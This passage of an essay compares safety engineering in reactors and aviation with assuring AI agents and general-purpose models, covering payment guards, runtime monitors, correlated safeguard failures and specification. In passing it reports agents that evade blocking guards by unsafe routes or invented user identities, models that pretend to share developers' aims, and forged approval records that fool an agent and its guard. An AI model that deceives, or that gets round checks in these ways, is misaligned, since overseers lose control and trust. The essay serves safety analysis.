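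| Shutdown systems | The reactor keeps running when it should stop | Redundant, independent channels, plus different backup equipment | Probability of failure on demand, which analysts disputed by a factor of almost 40 | Estimates helped regulators choose equipment, but the rule contains no probability | Shared faults in relays, drains and breakers |
| Submarines | Flooding the crew can't recover from, or a reactor accident | Signed evidence for every critical part; a reactor built for the worst credible case | Few published numbers; some likelihood grids and failure rates | Likelihood guides scenarios and maintenance, but can't replace missing evidence | Thresher sank; later success bred complacency; a reactor shutdown can endanger the boat |
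| Airliners | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | No single failure may cause it | One in a billion per flight hour for each such failure | One clause contains both, and one severity class triggers both | Boeing put an MCAS failure in too mild a class, so neither applied |

The submarine program uses few numerical estimates, so pairing fixed limits with risk estimates doesn't always require a full probabilistic risk assessment. In most of these cases, the problem began with an unquestioned assumption in the analysis, such as the height of a wave, the independence of two breakers or the skill of a pilot.

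The pairing rests on six conditions:

1. Engineers can write the unacceptable event as a measurable state, such as a fuel temperature.
2. A tested model links the design to that state, so that engineers can predict whether a given design will reach it.
3. The protective layers fail largely independently.
4. The design stays fixed after approval, or someone reviews each change.
5. There is a record of operation or testing.
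6. Someone can refuse permission.

Fixed limits depend most on the measurable state and the tested model, while risk estimates depend most on independence and the record. Both are much less useful if the design keeps changing or nobody has the authority to say no. No industry has met all six conditions perfectly.

### What is the system?

Whether AI meets these conditions depends on what counts as the system. Bloomfield and Rushby start from that question, because a machine's hazards lie in its surroundings. The FAA certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, but it assesses software only as part of a particular function in a particular airplane.

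Bloomfield and Rushby divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps. The developer of a general-purpose AI model struggles with the first five, which run from describing the environment to checking that the safety requirements cover every hazard, because it doesn't know what customers will use the model for. The next two steps, specifying how the system works and verifying that it works that way, are hard for any system built by machine learning, because nobody understands in detail how a trained model works. The last step is a safety case, which has to draw on the other seven.

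Each condition is therefore worth testing twice, once for a narrow software boundary around an AI agent and once for the behaviour of a general-purpose model. In a hypothetical example of the narrow boundary, a company lets an agent pay its invoices. A guard, which is an ordinary program between the agent and the bank, blocks any payment that would take the day's total to one recipient above $10,000. The wider case covers whatever a model might do for any user, with any tools.

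Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards. Writing in February 2025, they found that company frameworks relied instead on adjusting the model itself, which they compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. OpenAI has since added outside monitoring and containment. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn against the opposite mistake of drawing the boundary around the equipment or algorithm and leaving out the people who use it. The payment guard, for example, would let a thief collect $500,000 in a day through 50 recipients.

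### Measuring the event and predicting it

The invoice guard meets the first condition easily, because a sum of money defines the forbidden state. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) uses a similar cap as an example and requires the day to come from a trusted clock. An agent that could change the date could start a new total at any time.

Even a narrow boundary gets harder to measure as the agent's tools become more general. *Tether* (2026) includes a rule against uploading a file that the agent has copied from a protected one and not rewritten since. The guard can detect every copy if the agent can copy files only with a dedicated tool. But if the agent can run any command, the guard has only the command's text to check, and it can apply the rule only approximately because there are many ways to write a command that copies a file.

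Engineers often have nothing comparable to measure in a general-purpose model. EDF Energy explains that a reactor core can melt only through a sustained loss of adequate cooling, so engineers can watch for that one condition. An AI could help cause a pandemic in many ways, most of which would look like ordinary conversations about biology. Dietterich (2025) makes a related point in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*. Safety engineers begin by defining an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, such as freeway driving for an automated truck. They then divide it into scenarios and look for the hazards in each. General-purpose AI has no defined domain except in narrow applications.

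The answers also differ on whether there is a tested model that links design to outcome. Engineers can prove that the payment guard adds correctly, whatever the agent tries to do, and they can sometimes check longer sequences too. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent writes a plan, software verifies the plan against the rules before the agent uses any tool, and further software enforces the rules as the agent works. In the designers' benchmarks, the agents broke none of the stated rules and completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as agents with the best alternative systems. This is encouraging because CaMeL's restrictions had reduced the number of completed tasks.

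Such guarantees are limited. *What Can Be Enforced?* also considers a rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients. A proof that the guard enforces this rule assumes that a separate test correctly recognises personal data. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that monitors that check an agent as it works are the most practical tools available, but that their guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead.

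A general-purpose model is much harder to predict. Dietterich contrasts safety engineering with the usual machine learning practice of collecting as much data as possible, often data produced for other purposes. Learning theory guarantees accuracy only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. If users concentrate on situations that the data covered poorly, the errors can be arbitrarily large.

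For narrow systems, Dietterich proposes collecting data deliberately for every scenario and then checking what the system has learned between neighbouring examples. If $f$ is the learned function and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two neighbouring examples, engineers look for the largest gap between $f$ and a straight line:

$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \left| f(\alpha x_1 + (1-\alpha)x_2) - \left[\alpha f(x_1) + (1-\alpha) f(x_2)\right] \right|$$

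If an automated car has learned to keep 30 metres from the car ahead at 50 kilometres an hour and 40 metres at 60, it should keep about 35 metres at 55. If it keeps only 5, the difference from the expected distance is 30 metres, and the engineers know something is wrong. Dietterich cautions that methods for calculating this difference may not work for large systems. It is also unclear what would lie halfway between two questions to a chatbot.

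The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) finds that "coverage" is hard to define even for camera images, because images differ from one another in so many ways. It compares the 5% error rate that researchers consider excellent on a well-known image test with the failure rate below one in a billion that engineers expect of critical subsystems. It calls the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The comparison is a little unfair, because a car's camera takes many pictures of the same pedestrian, so misreading a few need not cause a failure. But the two rates differ by a factor of 50 million, so the gap would still be large after correcting for this.

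### Layers that fail together

AI companies often describe their safeguards as defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example with ten layers that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten layers fail together once in 10 billion times. If the failures always coincide, ten layers are no better than one. Even a small overlap greatly raises the risk, as it did for the reactor channels. If 5% of each layer's failures came from a cause that defeats all ten, the whole set would fail about once in 200 times.

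Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making models behave well with seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a model that pretends to share its developers' aims, to see how much the methods' failures might overlap. Five of the seven conditions threaten feedback from people, feedback from another AI, and supervision of a strong model by a weaker one, which are all inexpensive methods that fit the usual way of training a model. Debate between AIs in front of a human judge and direct changes to a model's internal representations complement each other better. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on reasoning about each method rather than on measured failures. They also left out monitoring and tests, so a company's full set of safeguards may be more diverse than the training methods alone.

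The payment guard does better, because a hidden instruction that fools a language model has no effect on a program that only adds up payments. Designers can lose this advantage by making the guard's rules more discriminating. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) finds that such rules depend on records that an attacker can write into. For example, if the guard allowed larger payments whenever the agent's files contained an approval, an attacker could forge one and deceive both the agent and the guard.

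Using AI to write the rules creates another possible link between the rules and the agent. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses a language model to translate written policies into formal rules, because coding them by hand is too slow for large policies. A conventional program then enforces the rules. If the agent runs on the same model as the translator, both may misread the same sentence of the policy. A telecoms engineer quoted in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) wanted AI-written code and AI-written guardrails kept separate for a similar reason.

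### Changing designs and short records

Before changing a nuclear plant, its owner must work out how the change would affect safety. AI developers replace whole models within months. An automotive engineer in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* said that assurance methods were two, three or four steps behind what companies were deploying.

This is less of a problem for a guard than for a model, because the guard's proof doesn't depend on which model it restricts. The company could replace its invoice agent and the $10,000 cap would still hold. A new model does change the guard's environment, though, and a more capable agent might find a flaw in the guard's software that its predecessor missed.

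The guard's advantage shrinks once people rely on what the model produces. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) considers a fictional robot manufacturer that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. The challenges it examines include growth in the AI's abilities during the period the safety case covers, and code already in customers' robots, which would remain there even if the agent were switched off.

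Dietterich thinks safety engineers should stop treating a design as finished and instead keep the whole design process ready to resume, so that developers can respond to new hazards. This suits AI better than a rule against changes would, but someone must still work out the effect of each change, which AI developers can so far do only by testing.

AI systems can build up an operating record much faster than reactors can. The 46,000 tests would take about 160 days on a reactor protection system but 77 minutes on the payment guard, at ten tests a second. A popular chatbot handles so many conversations that common faults should show up quickly. But the record is much weaker evidence about deliberate attacks, rare disasters and the next version of the model.

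Near misses could make the record more useful. Dietterich describes an automated car that must stay at least two metres from pedestrians. If a pedestrian sees it coming and jumps clear, the car's log shows that it kept the required distance. To detect the near miss, the software has to calculate what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still. The invoice agent could have a similar near miss if an employee deleted a fraudulent invoice just before the agent read it. The payment records would show nothing unusual.

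### Who can refuse, and by what standard?

The company that uses the invoice agent can refuse to connect it to the bank. In a regulated industry, an existing authority may also be able to refuse. An aviation regulator, for example, can reject an airplane whatever software it contains. American developers decide for themselves whether to release a general-purpose model.

Customers who want to make an informed decision often lack the evidence. Barrett and colleagues find that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model, which they could build into a case for their own system, but that frontier developers don't currently provide one. The researchers also worry that companies will use AI to write safety documents that look coherent but that nobody involved understands, so they propose testing whether the person making the decision can explain, predict and challenge the argument.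 They have designed such tests but haven't yet tried them on decision-makers.

A person who can refuse also needs a standard for deciding, and Bloomfield and Rushby's other main question is how good the system has to be. They consider this a social and political matter that engineers can't settle alone. In Britain, a public inquiry into nuclear power led to published guidance on what risks people should have to tolerate. Tolerance also varies with the technology, and they cite one judgment that deaths caused by automated vehicles are 100 times less tolerable than deaths caused by human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby think AI companies concentrate too much on extreme dangers, because a minor harm may also become intolerable when a widely used system repeats it on a vast scale.

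### Can anyone specify a general AI?

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has called the rejection of other fields' safety practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" that AI safety researchers have made. He wanted them to write hundreds of pages specifying how AI should behave and what errors are acceptable. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who used to work alongside engineers building spacecraft sensors and missile guidance, replies in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.)

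Byrnes describes engineers who know exactly what their device should do and in what conditions. They build models that predict its performance from the properties of its parts, then design tests whose measurements they can compare with those predictions. If a device passes a test but vibrates more than the model predicted, the engineers learn that there was something they didn't understand. Most AI tests produce only a score, with no prediction from theory to compare it with.

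Byrnes thinks a detailed specification is impossible for the most valuable kind of AGI, one that could found and run a company by itself. Nobody in 1994 could have told Amazon's founder how to run a cloud computing business, because no such business existed. Yet he considers the engineers' practices the "bare minimum" for any system that has to work the first time in a new situation, and he expects AGI to be such a system. He doesn't know how to apply them, but he guesses that a specification would have to describe an AI's motives instead of its actions.

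One objection is that developers need only specify what the AI must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes answers that a capable AI will find loopholes in the wording of any list of prohibitions. He adds that if the AI follows the spirit of the rules, a long list is no better than a single instruction not to do bad things. This is a strong argument against relying on written prohibitions alone. It is weaker against a guard that withholds the means to do something, although the guard's software can have loopholes too.

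A commenter suggested aiming for high reliability on much narrower tasks, such as resisting certain hacks 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compared this to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at less than 10 kilometres an hour and then driving it fast in cold rain. They disagree largely about where the boundary lies between controlled conditions and the conditions AI will face in use. A company can keep its invoice agent in controlled conditions by limiting its tools, and good engineering is worthwhile there. But companies will be able to earn far more from AI that works outside those conditions, and success within them is little evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

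### The argument from early reactors

The strongest argument for applying the older methods to AI is that reactor regulators also began without failure data. Wellock describes their early approach as "three D's": design basis accidents, deterministic design and defence in depth. Risk estimates came later. According to the American Nuclear Society, the Reactor Safety Study of the 1970s depended on more powerful computers, fault trees and a growing body of operating data. Even then, the AEC's Stephen Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" By this argument, AI regulators could start with fixed rules and add risk estimates as evidence accumulates.

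Early reactor engineers lacked data on failures but understood much of the physics. *The Commercial Demand is Born*, an account of early reactor safety, explains that designers limited how fast anyone could increase the chain reaction, which made a runaway reaction in a commercial plant seem implausible. Early calculations also showed that a large pipe break could melt the fuel even after the reactor had shut down, so regulators could write a rule about emergency cooling before any such pipe had broken. AI developers, however, can't yet calculate from a model's design what it will do in a new situation.

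Engineers understood the physics less completely than this reply implies, as the late discoveries about containments and brittle cladding showed. Regulators wrote useful rules anyway and allowed for their ignorance with large margins. But they knew which changes usually make a reactor safer, such as more cooling water and thicker steel. AI developers may not know which changes make a model safer. Dung and Mai warn that changing a model's internal representations to prevent deception might instead train it to deceive more effectively.

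A reactor also doesn't search for ways around its safeguards. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that when guards block an agent's prohibited action, the agent sometimes finds another unsafe route or invents a user's identity to get past a check. An event tree drawn before engineers add a guard may therefore omit the path the agent takes afterwards. People in older industries respond to safeguards too, as the operators at Three Mile Island did when they turned down the cooling, but they weren't searching for a way around them.

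This reply is weakest against rules that work without predicting behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civilian power reactor exploding like a bomb. The argument that the core doesn't contain enough fissile material is much stronger than a calculation that this is improbable. The fuel limit in the NRC's proposed microreactor rules works similarly. An AI agent without access to a company's bank account can't empty it, however clever it is, unless it gets access some other way. Early AI rules of this kind would need less theory than rules about what a model knows or intends, but they would also rule out many of the uses that make agents valuable.

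*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) draws the opposite lesson from nuclear history. It argues that Chernobyl taught engineers not to rely on external safety devices around an inherently unsafe reactor, and that developers should build good values into a model throughout its training. Safer reactor designs did matter, but engineers kept containments around them even though they can calculate how a reactor core will behave. Nobody can yet measure a model's values well enough to do without external safeguards.

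Research on the nuclear analogy is only partly helpful here. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works, many of them about weapons, arms races and treaties. Newer works examine domestic safety regulation and are quite optimistic that governments can adapt existing methods to AI. Hatz finds that critics of the analogy emphasise AI's rapid progress, the dominance of private companies, the difficulty of monitoring software, and the lack of agreement about the danger. She replies that even without close similarity, a comparison can provide concepts, show which policies are unlikely to work, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

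That is a good reason to study reactors, but it doesn't show that a fixed limit or a PRA would work for AI. The case for borrowing engineering's institutions is stronger than the case for borrowing its calculations. The works on domestic regulation recommend outside auditors, incident reports and a regulator with a clear mandate. A government can set these up before anyone has a good theory of how AI models behave, and the incident reports would start to build the record that risk estimates need.
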